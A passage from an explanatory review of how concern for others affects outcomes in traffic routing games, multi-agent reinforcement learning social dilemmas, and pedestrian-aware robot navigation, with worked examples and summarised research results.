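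Brown uses a network of this shape to find the worst that partial altruism can do. He assumes that some drivers are fully altruistic and the rest fully selfish, and that either group may be kept off some roads. Travel times must rise at a steady or increasing rate with traffic. The network must also be *series-parallel*, which means that it can be built up by joining roads end to end or side by side. If travel time depends on traffic raised to a power of at most *d*, the total can reach

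1 + *d* × (the smaller of the two groups' shares)

times what it would be if everyone were selfish. Brown calls this worst-case ratio the *perversity index*.

| Altruistic share | Straight-line delays (*d* = 1) | Steep delays (*d* = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 3 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 1.4 |

The harm peaks at an even split because each wasted trip requires both an altruist who gives up a place and a selfish driver who fills it. Few places come free when there are few altruists, and when there are few selfish drivers, most of the free places stay empty and the remaining traffic speeds up.

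The title of Brown's paper compares two worst cases that come from different networks. When delay on each road rises in a straight line with traffic, selfish drivers' total travel time is never more than 4/3 of the lowest possible. For any share of altruistic drivers between a third and two-thirds, the total on some network exceeds that limit. This doesn't mean that partial altruism is worse than selfishness on most networks, or on any particular one. On the two roads between the towns, it was better at every share of altruistic drivers.

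### Conditions under which altruists always help

Hill and Brown (2024), in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, prove that adding altruists never raises the total if the network meets three conditions:

- It is series-parallel.
- Altruistic and selfish drivers can use the same routes.
- Every route that the roads make possible is open.

This is consistent with Brown's earlier result, because his worst case doesn't meet the second condition. If the driverless cars could use the reserved road, they would take it, since they would delay nobody there, and the total would stay at 2,000 hours.

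Hill and Brown show why the third condition is needed with an example equivalent to a road network with a banned turn. Drivers take road A or B to a midpoint, then road C or D to the end, but they can't go from B to C. A fifth road bypasses the midpoint and takes 3 hours. When everyone is selfish, half the drivers take A and C, the other half take B and D, and each trip takes 2 hours. When half the drivers become altruistic, they take the bypass, and the selfish drivers take A and D. Those two roads are exactly as busy as before, so the selfish drivers still need 2 hours, and each altruist spends an extra hour without saving anyone time.

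The guarantee would apply to few real cities. An ordinary street grid isn't series-parallel, because its side streets link one route to another. Such links can produce *Braess's paradox*, in which opening an extra road makes everyone's journey longer.

### Predicting the effect on a particular network

Yi and Wei take one network at a time and ask what happens when a share of its traffic becomes altruistic. All drivers share one origin and one destination, and they can use every route. The travel time on each road is

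*t*(*f*) = *kf*ⁿ + *b*

where *f* is the traffic on the road, *b* is the travel time when it is empty, *k* sets how strongly traffic slows it, and *n* is at least 1 and is the same for every road. Yi and Wei prove that the social cost at equilibrium then has only one possible value, so the answer doesn't depend on which equilibrium the drivers happen to reach.

They give a sufficient condition for each of the three possible effects.

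**Altruists lower the total cost, or at least don't raise it,** if no route ends up with more selfish drivers than it had drivers before altruists replaced some of them. In that case, the altruists haven't pushed others onto different routes. This condition always holds when the network is a chain of junctions with one or more parallel roads between each junction and the next.

**Altruists have no effect** if every route takes the same time when empty. The routes then differ only in the delay that traffic adds, and altruistic drivers multiply that delay by the same number on every route, so they rank the routes in the same order as selfish drivers. The three cars on the two-lane road were a similar case, since neither lane had any delay when empty.

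A small share of altruists does harm if they all prefer a route that selfish drivers avoid, and they lose more time on it than the others save by changing their own routes. This condition applies only if delays rise in a straight line with traffic, the altruists have a single favourite route, every unused route is strictly slower than the used ones, and no used route is an algebraic combination of the others. Used routes meet the last requirement if each includes a road that no other used route does.

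Yi and Wei illustrate the harm with a network of six roads. Drivers go from S to T, either directly or through junctions A and B.

| Road | Travel time |
|---|---|
| S to A | 1 + 10*f* |
| A to T | 8 + 5*f* |
| S to B | 7 + 2*f* |
| B to T | 1 + 5*f* |
| Between A and B | 1 + 3*f* |
| S to T directly | 18.3 + *f* |

When everyone is selfish, the drivers use three routes: through A, through B, and through A and then B. Each takes 13.89 units of time, and nobody uses the direct road because it takes 18.3.

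An altruistic driver who leaves the route through A for the direct road loses 4.41 units. The other drivers would save 4.89 units between them if none of them changed route, but the selfish drivers do. For every 100 altruists who take the direct road, about 22 more drivers take the route through both junctions, which uses three roads and causes the most delay to others. As a result, each altruist saves the others only 4.38 units, slightly less than the 4.41 the altruist loses.

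Social cost therefore rises until the altruistic share reaches about 5%. The increase, calculated from the delay formulas, is less than a tenth of a percent, from 13.892 to about 13.905. Above that share, altruists use other routes as well, and social cost starts to fall. With a faster direct road (11 + 7*f*), Yi and Wei found that social cost fell overall as the altruistic share grew, though it stayed the same over some ranges.

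### Central control and planning ahead

Yi and Wei prove that coordinating the altruistic cars through a central controller makes no difference to this problem when travel times are convex, which means that each extra car slows a road by at least as much as the one before. In their model, the controller and the human drivers choose at the same time. The controller picks the best routes for its fleet given where the human drivers are, without accounting for where they will go next, and altruistic cars acting separately already do the same.

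A controller that anticipates how human drivers will respond can avoid the harm. In the three-road example, it would predict that human drivers would fill the middle road, and would leave its own cars there. Such a controller never has to do worse than selfish cars, because it can always send its fleet where selfish cars would have gone. Game theorists call it a *Stackelberg game* when one side moves first and the others respond. *Stackelberg Routing of Autonomous Cars in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks* (2022) proves that one strategy of this kind lowers the price of anarchy on networks of any shape with straight-line delays.

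*When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (Wang, He and Li, 2026) applies the idea to a stretch of motorway where an entrance and an exit are close together, so cars joining and leaving must cross paths. Cars going straight on can stay in the lane beside the ramps or move to the inner lane. The altruistic fleet chooses first, anticipating how selfish drivers will respond. Social cost never rises as the fleet's share grows, but it stays the same over long ranges and falls only when the share passes certain thresholds.

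The flat ranges occur because human drivers cancel out the fleet's choices. While human drivers are using both options, the two must take equally long. If a few fleet cars change lanes, the same number of human drivers therefore change the other way, and the traffic ends up as it was. The fleet begins to make a difference when too few human drivers are left to do this.

Wang and colleagues fitted their delay formulas to 415 runs of a traffic simulator and checked the predicted lane choices against another 320 runs. The formulas suit flowing traffic but are less reliable once queues form, when drivers would most need the fleet's help.

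### Considerate agents can get stuck

Cars on a motorway are so numerous that each one hardly affects the others. If they are all fully altruistic, every equilibrium has the lowest possible social cost, whatever the shape of the network. This isn't guaranteed for a few delivery vans or warehouse robots, because each one noticeably affects the others and the group may improve only if several of them change together.

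Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues collect worst-case results for such small groups when delays rise linearly and everyone has the same caring weight. On general networks, the price of anarchy can reach (5 + 4*w*)/(2 + *w*), a bound Caragiannis and colleagues proved earlier. If each player picks one road from the same set, it can reach only 4/(3 + *w*). These formulas hold for weights up to 1. The last row of the table uses the formulas for higher weights in Bilò (2013), *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context*.

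| Caring weight | Any network | One road each, same choice for all |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 1.14 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.25 |

Concern for others can make the worst case worse, as an example from Chen and colleagues shows. Three drivers use three busy roads and three quiet roads. A busy road takes 2 minutes for each car on it, and a quiet road takes 1 minute for each car on it. Each driver has a short route over one busy road and one quiet road, and a long route over the other two busy roads and another driver's quiet road. If all three take their short routes, each trip takes 3 minutes, for a total of 9. If all three take their long routes, each trip takes 9 minutes, for a total of 27.

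Suppose all three drivers are on their long routes. A driver who switches to the short route cuts their own trip to 8 minutes but adds a minute to the other two drivers' combined time. A selfish driver would switch. The others would then gain by switching too, and all three would end up with 3-minute trips. A driver with a caring weight of 1 has no reason to switch, because the total would still be 27 minutes. The drivers can therefore stay on the long routes indefinitely, because none of them makes the first switch that would lead to much shorter trips for everyone.

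Concern for others can also raise the total cost when people share a bill. Suppose ten firms share a depot that costs 20 a day, so each pays 2, and another depot would cost 1 a day however many firms used it. A selfish firm would move and halve its bill. But the other nine would still have to pay 20 between them, so a firm with a caring weight of 0.5 counts the cost as 11 whether it stays or goes, and it has no reason to move. If all ten firms have this weight and stay, they pay 20 times as much as they need to. Chen and colleagues prove that in games of this kind, the worst selfish equilibrium costs ten firms ten times the minimum, and that the ratio grows without limit as the weight approaches 1.

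Concern does improve the best equilibrium. For straight-line delays, Chen and colleagues prove that its social cost is at most 2/(1 + *w*) times the minimum, so at a weight of 1 it equals the minimum. The three drivers would stay on their short routes if they started there. A designer of considerate agents may therefore need to give them a good starting point or a way to agree to switch together.

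Even in the one-road case, the ratio can still get close to 2 if players pick their roads at random, whatever their weights. Uneven concern is also riskier than even concern. Bilò studies players who each have a separate weight for every other player, as in the relationship games described earlier. If nobody cares more about another player than about themselves, the worst ratio is 17/3, or about 5.7, compared with 3 when everyone has a weight of 1. The ratio has no upper limit if somebody does care more about another player than about themselves.

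*Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games* (Hill, Brown and Paarporn, 2024) looks for similar traps outside traffic, in large populations where everyone has the same two options. In one prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 21 points each and two defectors get 20 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 22 and the cooperator gets 1. Selfish players all defect and average 20 points. They would average 21 if everyone cooperated. But the average is lowest, at about 16, when 47% cooperate.

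At that low point, an altruist who switches either way makes almost no difference to the total, so altruists can settle there if they make up at least 47% of the population. The average is then 20% lower than if everyone had been selfish. The cooperators bear the whole loss, getting about 10 points each while the defectors get about 21. This equilibrium is fragile, because every altruist would want to cooperate if a few more people did, or to defect if a few more people defected. Hill and colleagues prove that altruists can do harm in these games only if there are enough of them and each extra cooperator adds more to the total than the one before.

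### Using these results in design

A higher worst-case ratio doesn't mean that a given group of agents will do worse. The general bound rises from 2.5 to 3 as the caring weight goes from 0 to 1, but researchers constructed a different network for each figure, making each as bad as possible. On the network that is worst for considerate drivers, selfish drivers could do much better. The bounds also don't show how common bad networks are.

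With a bound, a designer knows the most that the total cost can rise. If 5% of the cars on a series-parallel network become altruistic and delays rise linearly with traffic, Brown's formula guarantees that the total will rise by no more than 5%. A planner can also check Hill and Brown's conditions on a map, where a banned turn or a road closed to driverless cars is a reason to look more closely.

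Yi and Wei cite a proof by Brown and Marden that if a routing rule ignores the network's shape and improves traffic on some networks, it must worsen traffic on others. A fleet operator therefore needs local traffic data as well as a good caring weight. Yi and Wei's test for harm uses such data, but it covers only small altruistic shares and a single origin and destination, while a real city has thousands of each. For a whole city, the operator would probably have to simulate the traffic, including how human drivers would change their routes in response to the fleet.

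## How much must agents care before a group cooperates?

On some road networks, altruistic drivers made sacrifices that helped nobody. This can't happen in a social dilemma as Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) define it, because the group's total reward rises whenever one more agent cooperates. Cooperating can still reduce the agent's own reward, so the researchers asked how much an agent must care about others for cooperation to be worthwhile.

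One measure uses a contract called *reward exchange*, in which every agent keeps a share *s* of the reward it earns and divides the rest equally among the others. At *s* = 1 the agents are selfish. The *self-interest level* is the largest share that agents can keep while cooperating is still the best choice for each of them, whatever the others do. If the level is high, agents need only a little concern for each other to cooperate.

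### Four players and a common pot

In the earlier public goods game, four players have ten coins each, and a central authority doubles whatever they put into a pot and shares it equally. Under the contract, a coin that a player keeps is worth *s* to them. A coin in the pot becomes two, so each player gets half a coin. Each then passes the same share of that half coin to the others, so all four still end up with half a coin. A player therefore gains more by contributing a coin than by keeping it if *s* is below 0.5, which is the self-interest level.

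Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, give the general rule. If the authority multiplies contributions by *k* and there are *n* players, contributing pays when

*s* < *k*/*n*

The multiplier can also fall as contributions grow. If the authority triples each player's first five coins and doubles the rest, four players who keep between 0.5 and 0.75 of their rewards contribute five coins each. They contribute all ten only if they keep less than 0.5.

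The rule seems to make large groups hopeless. With a multiplier of 2, a hundred players would each have to give away more than 98% of their rewards. But each of the 99 others gets only a small part of that. The caring weight, which compares an agent's stake in one other agent's reward with its stake in its own, is

*w* = (1 − *s*) / ((*n* − 1) × *s*)

| Players | Self-interest level | Caring weight needed |
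|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.49 |

The weight levels off at 0.5 because, in a large group, contributing a coin costs the player almost one coin and gives the others almost two in total. A designer who can set the caring weight directly therefore has an easier job than agents who must hand over real rewards. In any social dilemma of this kind, it is enough for each agent to keep 1/*n* of its own reward, since that gives a caring weight of 1 and every agent then maximises the group's total.

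### Who should share with whom

Equal sharing can be more than cooperation requires. Suppose each of two agents can either take 1 point for itself or give the other 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma with a self-interest level of 3/4. If each agent keeps 3/4 of its points and passes the rest to the other, it gets 3/4 of a point from taking, and the same from giving, because a quarter of the 3 points comes back to it.

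In a 2023 paper, Willis and colleagues extend this game to three agents in two ways. In one version, an agent's 3 points are split equally between the other two. In the other, the agents form a ring and all 3 points go to the next agent. If each agent divides the reward it gives away equally between the others, the level is 3/5 in both versions. But an agent in the ring depends on only one other agent, so it can keep 3/4 of its reward and give the rest to the agent that helps it. This holds for a ring of any size, whereas equal sharing among ten agents would let each keep only 1/4. Unequal sharing doesn't raise the level in the first version, because each agent needs help from both others.

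The same reasoning can apply when every agent affects every other. In a third version, the agents form a circle, and an agent's influence halves with each step away from it. Each agent needs to share only with its two nearest neighbours, and can keep at least 3/7 however large the group becomes. Warehouse robots that mostly delay their immediate neighbours might need a contract like this.

To find the best contract, Willis and colleagues use a program that checks every combination of choices. In one test on a laptop, the program took about 86 seconds for 17 agents, and each additional agent roughly tripled the time. The method also needs a complete table of payoffs, which nobody has for a game that lasts thousands of steps.

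### Finding the level by training agents

For longer games, Willis and colleagues estimated the level through reinforcement learning in 2025. They used three simulated worlds from Melting Pot, a collection of test games for groups of agents:

- In Commons Harvest, seven agents earn a point for each apple they eat. Apples grow back faster when more remain nearby, and a patch that loses its last apple stays bare.
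- In Clean Up, seven agents also earn a point per apple, but apples grow only while a nearby river is clean enough. Cleaning it earns nothing.
- In Externality Mushrooms, five agents choose between colours. A red mushroom gives its eater 1 point, a green one gives 2 points shared among everyone, and a blue one gives 3 points shared among everyone except the eater. Orange mushrooms destroy red ones. Eating any mushroom makes more of its colour grow.

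Each agent learned separately. The experimenters began training with one selfish agent and added other selfish agents one at a time. They then introduced reward exchange and lowered *s* in steps, with 9,000 episodes at each step, until every agent weighted each other agent's reward as much as its own. They started from selfish behaviour because agents that abandon it at a given *s* would probably learn to cooperate from other starting points too.

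They repeated everything with five random seeds, so each of the five sets of agents started differently. To pick the level, they found the value of *s* with the highest average total reward, then compared the other values with it using Dunnett's test, which compares several averages with a single reference. The level was the largest *s* whose average was not significantly lower than the highest, with a cut-off of *p* = 0.1.

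| Share kept | Caring weight | Commons Harvest, total reward | Clean Up, total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 0.4 | **540** | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 510 | **4,613** |
| 0.22 | 0.6 | 524 | 4,289 |

The estimated level is therefore between 0.29 and 0.33 in Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 in Clean Up. Cooperation needed a caring weight between 0.33 and 0.4 in Commons Harvest and between 0.4 and 0.5 in Clean Up. The difference between the worlds depends on the significance cut-off. The *p*-value for a share of 0.29 in Clean Up was 0.06, so both worlds would have had the same level with the more common cut-off of 0.05.

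"Cooperation" here also means matching the best result these agents achieved together. In Commons Harvest that result was poor, with seven agents collecting fewer apples than one agent alone. Willis and colleagues point out that once the agents shared everything equally, all seven would have gained if six had stood in an empty corner and let the seventh harvest alone.

In recordings of Clean Up from before the reward exchange, three agents cleaned the river at the start, left when apples appeared, and came back only when the apples stopped growing. After the exchange, one of the three cleaned full-time. It ate no apples and received only its share of the others' rewards. If the designer had given the agents a caring weight without actually transferring rewards, that agent would have received nothing.

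Externality Mushrooms has no self-interest level because it isn't a social dilemma. Reward exchange didn't raise the total reward, which was highest when one agent behaved selfishly. In the long run, even a selfish agent does better by eating green mushrooms, since more of them grow and it gets a share whenever another agent eats one. Selfish agents trained with all five present from the start didn't learn this and ate almost only red mushrooms. Those that had gained companions one at a time ate more green ones. So a group can do badly because its members haven't learned what is good for them, and in that case more concern for others may not help.

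In a further test on Commons Harvest and Clean Up, the experimenters grouped agents that had only trained alone. These agents learned to cooperate even when they kept slightly more of their own reward than the self-interest level, though they took longer. The level may therefore overstate how much concern new agents need, because it reflects the concern needed to break selfish habits. The new agents did best at the level itself, better than when they shared all rewards equally. Willis and colleagues suggest this is because an agent learns more easily when more of its reward depends on its own actions.

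### Disliking unequal outcomes

Before this work, researchers had tried to get learning agents to cooperate by making them dislike inequality. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, took a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had proposed to explain how people behave in experiments. Agent *i*, with reward *r*ᵢ, maximises

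*r*ᵢ − α/(*n* − 1) × Σ max(*r*ⱼ − *r*ᵢ, 0) − β/(*n* − 1) × Σ max(*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ, 0)

where the sums run over the other agents. The α term is a penalty for being behind, a simple model of envy. The β term is a penalty for being ahead, a simple model of guilt.

In the coin game, suppose the other three players contribute everything. A player who also contributes everything gets 20 coins, like everyone else. A player who keeps the ten coins gets 25 and leaves the others with 15, an outcome worth 25 − 10β to that player. Contributing is therefore better if β is above 0.5. But if nobody else contributes, a player who puts in ten coins gets only 5 back and falls behind the others, so both the lost coins and the α term count against contributing. Dislike of inequality can sustain cooperation among players who expect others to contribute, but it doesn't start cooperation. With reward exchange below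 the self-interest level, contributing is better in both cases.

Hughes and colleagues tested groups of five agents in earlier versions of Clean Up and Commons Harvest. Agents could also fine one another, which took 1 point from the agent imposing the fine and 50 from its target. Rewards arrive at different times, so the agents compared running totals in which older rewards counted for less.

When all five agents in the cleaning game felt guilt, meaning they disliked being ahead, two of them cleaned consistently and the group's total reward was high. Envy didn't help there, but in the harvesting game a single envious agent was enough to preserve the apples, because it fined agents that ate too many. The fines used up much of the gain. In both games, a greedy agent gets its apples at once and the damage comes later, so an immediate penalty for inequality gives the agents an early signal of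 the harm. When the experimenters delayed the penalty, the benefit disappeared.

These results have not carried over well to other settings. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) put seven inequality-averse agents, rather than five, into a harvesting world. The agents nearly stopped harvesting or fined one another, and their average total reward was −1,935. In Clean Up, agents with a strong dislike of being ahead stopped eating. An agent that has just eaten an apple looks better off than one that is cleaning, even though the cleaner will soon have apples to eat.

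Mohamed and colleagues got much better results in Clean Up when the agents also estimated future earnings. The five agents then split both the cleaning and the apples about equally. Agents that added the others' average outcome to their own produced 1,530 apples, about 14% more, but the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning and the poorest earned nothing. Giving weight to others' outcomes gives agents a reason to get the river clean but doesn't determine which of them do the work.

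Concern for others and dislike of inequality may work best together. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) combined them in pairs of agents playing a version of the cleaning game in which cleaning failed half the time. Both agents cleaned regularly in 9 of 10 runs, compared with 2 of 10 for the 2018 method and none for agents that maximised the total. More concern for the other agent increased cleaning, while a stronger preference for equality mainly made the agents share it more evenly.

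Equality can be the wrong target when agents start from different positions. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) describes two prisoners, one of whom has an earlier conviction that adds five years to any sentence. If both cooperate, the one without a record serves 1 year and the other serves 6. If the one with the record betrays the other, they serve 5 and 3 years respectively. Betrayal shrinks the gap from five years to two, so a penalty for inequality encourages it. Demir and colleagues instead measure each agent's reward on a scale from the worst to the best it has received so far. In unequal versions of the standard games, agents using their method learned to cooperate sooner.

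Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, change how the total is calculated. They add up the logarithms of the agents' rewards, so a point counts for more when it goes to an agent that has little. Suppose two agents get 4 points each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and leaves the cooperator with 1. With ordinary rewards, a caring weight of 1/3 makes cooperation the better choice whatever the other agent does. Logarithms make cooperation easier to maintain, because a weight of 0.16, the threshold that Xu and colleagues derive, is enough to stop an agent defecting against a cooperator. They also make cooperation harder to start, because cooperating with a defector leaves an agent with so little that it would take a weight of about 0.76.

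### Mixing agents with different orientations

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents different social value orientations, the angles that the slider test measures in people. An agent's angle set its target for how rewards should be split. At 45° it aimed for the others' average reward to equal its own, and at 90° it aimed for the others to get everything. It received its own reward minus a penalty for missing the target.

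Each population had 30 agents, which played in random groups of five. In some populations all agents had the same orientation, and in others their orientations varied around an average. The table gives the average total reward, with an equality score in brackets that runs from 0 (one agent gets everything) to 1 (all agents get the same).

| Population | Harvesting game | Cleaning game |
|---|---|---|
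| All at 45° | 666 (0.97) | 1 (0.54) |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 (0.95) | 6 (0.38) |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 (0.76) | 1,939 (0.87) |
| All at 90° | 1,553 (0.29) | 564 (0.41) |

Even when every agent wants the others to have the reward, some agents must eat the apples that provide it. Most agents at 90° learned to support the group, and a few ended up with nearly all the rewards. In both games, median rewards were higher in mixed populations than in uniform ones, which McKee and colleagues attribute to diversity.

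The evidence for that is weaker than it looks. They trained no uniform population at 75°, so the mixed population's success may come from its average orientation rather than from mixing. At 45°, where they trained both kinds, mixing made little difference. Among the mixed populations, a wider spread of orientations helped somewhat in the harvesting game when the average was high, but had no significant effect of this kind in the cleaning game.

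### Hidden rewards and agents that don't share

In most of these experiments, the agents could see each other's exact rewards. A delivery robot can't see the reward of a rival or a pedestrian. Mohamed and colleagues therefore hid each agent's reward from the others. Each agent learned to predict its own reward from its observations and actions, then predicted the others' rewards from theirs in the same way.

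In Clean Up, these agents produced about as much as, or more than, agents that saw the true rewards, but in Commons Harvest they produced less. During training, they still had access to what the other agents saw and did, information that competing firms would be unlikely to share. When each agent could see only part of the map, the inequality-averse version that had shared the work evenly in Clean Up failed because its estimates of future earnings became misleading.

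Like the earlier method in which a robot imagined itself in a cat's place, this method assumes that everyone values things the same way. When two of five agents valued apples twice as much as the rest, the group still cooperated, but no method gave those two more apples.

Reward exchange needs a currency that all the agents value equally and a contract that they can't break. Some agents may also have no reason to sign. In the game of chicken, for example, an agent that expects the other to give way can get 4 points by pushing ahead, but only 3 if it signs a contract that makes both cooperate.

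An agent that stays outside the contract can do very well. Suppose each of four players has ten coins and only three sign, but they still give the fourth an equal part of what they share. The signers now gain by contributing only if they keep less than 0.4 of their rewards. An agreement to keep 0.45, which was low enough when all four signed, would no longer get them to contribute. If they had agreed to keep 0.25, they would still contribute, and each would finish with 11.25 coins while the fourth player finished with 36.25.

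The three can protect themselves by sharing their rewards only with each other. The threshold then returns to 0.5, and each of the three gets 15 coins while the newcomer gets 25. The newcomer still gains from the pot without paying into it, but no longer collects part of the others' rewards.

Dislike of inequality offers less protection against free riders. With one free rider in the coin game, the β that a player needs in order to contribute rises from 0.5 to at least 0.75, and it is higher if the player also dislikes being behind. Hughes and colleagues called their guilty agents "quite exploitable" because cooperation in the cleaning game depended on the whole group feeling guilt. They didn't test what happens when a selfish newcomer joins a group that has already learned to cooperate.

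## How do robots move among pedestrians without imposing on them?

A pedestrian can't sign a contract with a passing robot, so the robot's designer has to build concern for pedestrians into how it picks a path. Most planners add a *discomfort cost* to the length of each path. In *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation*, Mavrogiannis, Baldini and colleagues (2021) multiply the discomfort by a weight that acts as the caring weight *w*.

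The planner rules out any path that hits a wall or a person. The discomfort a path causes depends on where people will be. The robot has to estimate where they are going and how much they mind being crowded.

### Personal space on a grid

In the 1960s the anthropologist Edward T. Hall described four zones around a person: intimate space up to about 45 centimetres, personal space up to 1.2 metres, social space up to 3.6 metres, and public space beyond that. A robot's planner can use these zones by assigning larger penalties to positions closer to a person.

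Suppose a robot has to reach a point 6 metres straight ahead on a floor divided into one-metre squares. It can move only up, down, left or right. Halfway along the direct path, two people stand talking, one on each side and each a metre from it. Entering a square in one person's personal space causes 1 point of discomfort. Entering the square between the two people causes 8 points, 1 for each of them and 6 for interrupting.

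The shortest path runs between the pedestrians. The robot could also pass close behind one of them, or go a metre wider and disturb nobody. The table shows the sum of distance and weighted discomfort for each path, with the robot's choice in bold.

| Path | Metres | Discomfort | *w* = 0.25 | *w* = 1 | *w* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between the talkers | 6 | 8 | **8** | 14 | 30 |
| Close behind one of them | 10 | 1 | 10.25 | **11** | 13 |
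| Wide of both | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 | **12** |

The robot stops interrupting once *w* passes 4/7 (about 0.57) and takes the widest path once *w* passes 2. But a weight of 1 here means only that one point of discomfort counts as much as one metre of travel.

### Teaching a planner to queue

Many planners search for a path with a method called A*. It explores the floor step by step, always continuing from the position that looks cheapest overall. Eirale and colleagues add discomfort to the formula that ranks the positions:

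*f*(*s*) = *g*ₙ(*s*) + *h*ₙ(*s*) + *w* × [*g*ₛ(*s*) + *h*ₛ(*s*)]

*g* is the cost of getting to position *s*, and *h* is an estimate of the cost from there to the goal. The subscript n marks travel and the subscript s marks the social penalty. The estimate matters because a path may look harmless until its last few steps, when it cuts into a queue.

To get that estimate, Eirale and colleagues used the queue-joining agent described earlier. They trained it on a 30-by-30 grid with two people queuing at the goal and an invisible barrier around the queue, open only at the back. As the agent learned, it kept a separate running estimate of the penalties for crossing the barrier. The researchers then discarded what it had learned about reaching the goal and gave the penalty estimate to A*.

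Ordinary A* drove the robot straight into the queue, while the new planner took it to the back. On a 100-by-100 grid, the penalty affected the path only once the robot was near the queue, so the rest of the trip was as direct as before. Eirale and colleagues also retrained the agent on more realistic simulated scenes. They show example paths but no success rates, and the robot always had the exact position of everyone in the queue, with no bystanders present. At a real bus stop, working out who is queuing may be harder than planning the path.

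### Predicting the risk of a collision

*Learning to Navigate Socially Through Proactive Risk Perception* (Xiao, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) builds on Falcon, an existing navigation system that learns from rewards and penalties. Falcon penalises collisions, being within 2 metres of a person, and standing where somebody is about to walk. The second penalty shrinks exponentially with distance, so it is about 2.7 times as large at half a metre as at a metre and a half. The third is smaller for conflicts further in the future.

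The robot learns nothing about a person from these penalties until it gets close to them or blocks their way. Xiao and colleagues therefore made the network estimate a risk score for each nearby person during training. The score is 1 within 2 metres and falls linearly to 0 at 4 metres and beyond. It isn't part of the robot's reward, but learning to estimate it makes the network track how far away people are. The robot doesn't need the score after training.

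They entered the system in a 2025 competition that used Social-HM3D, a set of 844 scanned indoor scenes with up to six simulated people in each. The robot had depth images, a record of its own movement and the direction of its goal, but no map. The final test had about 500 trips through scenes the robots had never encountered.

| Entry | Reached the goal | Time at least 0.5 m from everyone | Trips with a collision | Total score |
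|---|---|---|---|---|
| First place | 66.0% | 86.3% | 32.4% | 0.702 |
| Xiao and colleagues, second | 65.6% | 86.1% | 33.0% | 0.699 |
| Tenth place | 62.2% | 86.9% | 30.8% | 0.675 |
| Falcon, the baseline | 54.0% | 86.3% | 39.2% | 0.625 |

Xiao and colleagues' robot reached its goal more often than the baseline and hit people less often, though it still hit somebody on a third of its trips. The researchers also write that their method helps the robot respect personal space, but it scored slightly lower than the baseline on that measure. The comparison somewhat favors the baseline, because a collision ends the trip, and a robot that fails early has less time to crowd people.

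### Do the measures agree?

The entry in tenth place had the best personal-space score of all 16 and the fewest collisions. It ranked low because of how the competition calculates the total:

0.4 × success rate + 0.3 × path efficiency + 0.3 × personal-space score

Personal space makes up 30% of the score but hardly affected the ranking. Personal-space scores ranged only from 85.8% to 86.9%, which could change the total by about 0.003 at most, while success rates ranged from 54% to 66%, which could change it by 0.048. Collisions count only indirectly, mainly because a trip with a collision counts as a failure.

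The half-metre limit is also close to the edge of Hall's intimate zone. A robot that passed everyone at 60 centimetres would get full marks, although it would be well inside their personal space.

Another possible measure is the delay the robot causes, which a simulator can calculate by running the same scene with and without the robot. This measure can easily conflict with the half-metre limit. A robot that stops 60 centimetres in front of a wheelchair on a narrow pavement respects the limit but may delay the wheelchair user by a minute, while a robot that passes a walker at 40 centimetres breaks the limit and may delay nobody.

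Researchers can also ask people to rate the robot. Ratings can reveal harms that distance and delay don't, such as fright, but simulated people can't give ratings. The competition used neither ratings nor delay.

### Why careful robots freeze

In the late 1990s, two robots, RHINO and MINERVA, guided thousands of museum visitors in Germany and the United States. According to Mavrogiannis and colleagues, their navigation software treated people as obstacles that didn't react. Such robots tend to block people's way and sometimes end up in a "reciprocal dance", in which the robot moves unexpectedly, the person dodges unpredictably, and the two keep sidestepping each other like people who meet in a corridor.

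Designers made robots predict where people would go and allow for errors in those predictions, but this can leave a robot unable to move. Suppose the area a walker might occupy widens by 30 centimetres on each side every second. The predicted area five seconds ahead is then 3 metres wide, so two walkers can fill a pavement 4 metres across. The planner finds no safe path and the robot stops, even though both walkers would have made room for it. Trautman and colleagues named this the *freezing robot problem* and suggested that the robot should expect people to cooperate.

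A robot that predicts people will step aside can take advantage of them, so a considerate planner also needs to count the detours it causes. Falcon partly does this by penalizing the robot for standing in someone's way.

A robot can also freeze because its rule for giving way is too strict, like the driverless car that couldn't set off when every route had puddles. If pulling out of a driveway onto a busy pavement always delays somebody by 2 seconds, a robot with a rule against delaying anyone will never leave.

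Two robots that yield to others can also block each other. In *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?*, Tu describes a standoff between two delivery robots outside a Miami restaurant that ended only when one backed out.

*SOCIALMAPF* (Chandra, Maligi and colleagues, 2022) proposes settling such conflicts by auction. The highest bidder goes through the doorway first and pays for the delay to those behind. Suppose Alice is rushing to hospital and bids 10, while Bob is going shopping and bids 4. If going second is worth half as much as going first, Bob loses 2 by waiting, so Alice pays 2. As in the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, nobody gains by exaggerating. However, the bidders need a shared digital currency, so this could work between robots from rival firms but not between a robot and a passer-by.

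### Where the discomfort costs come from

Both 2025 systems use penalties that their designers wrote by hand. These are easy to inspect and change, but somebody has to think of each custom and put a number on it. Numbers chosen for one culture or setting may also not suit another. Hall based his distances mostly on middle-class Americans from the north-east and warned that other cultures differ. Even within one culture, people accept a stranger standing much closer in a lift than in an empty hall. Fortune reported that a co-founder of Serve Robotics told an audience the company's robots go through a kind of culture shock when they move from the West Coast to the East Coast.

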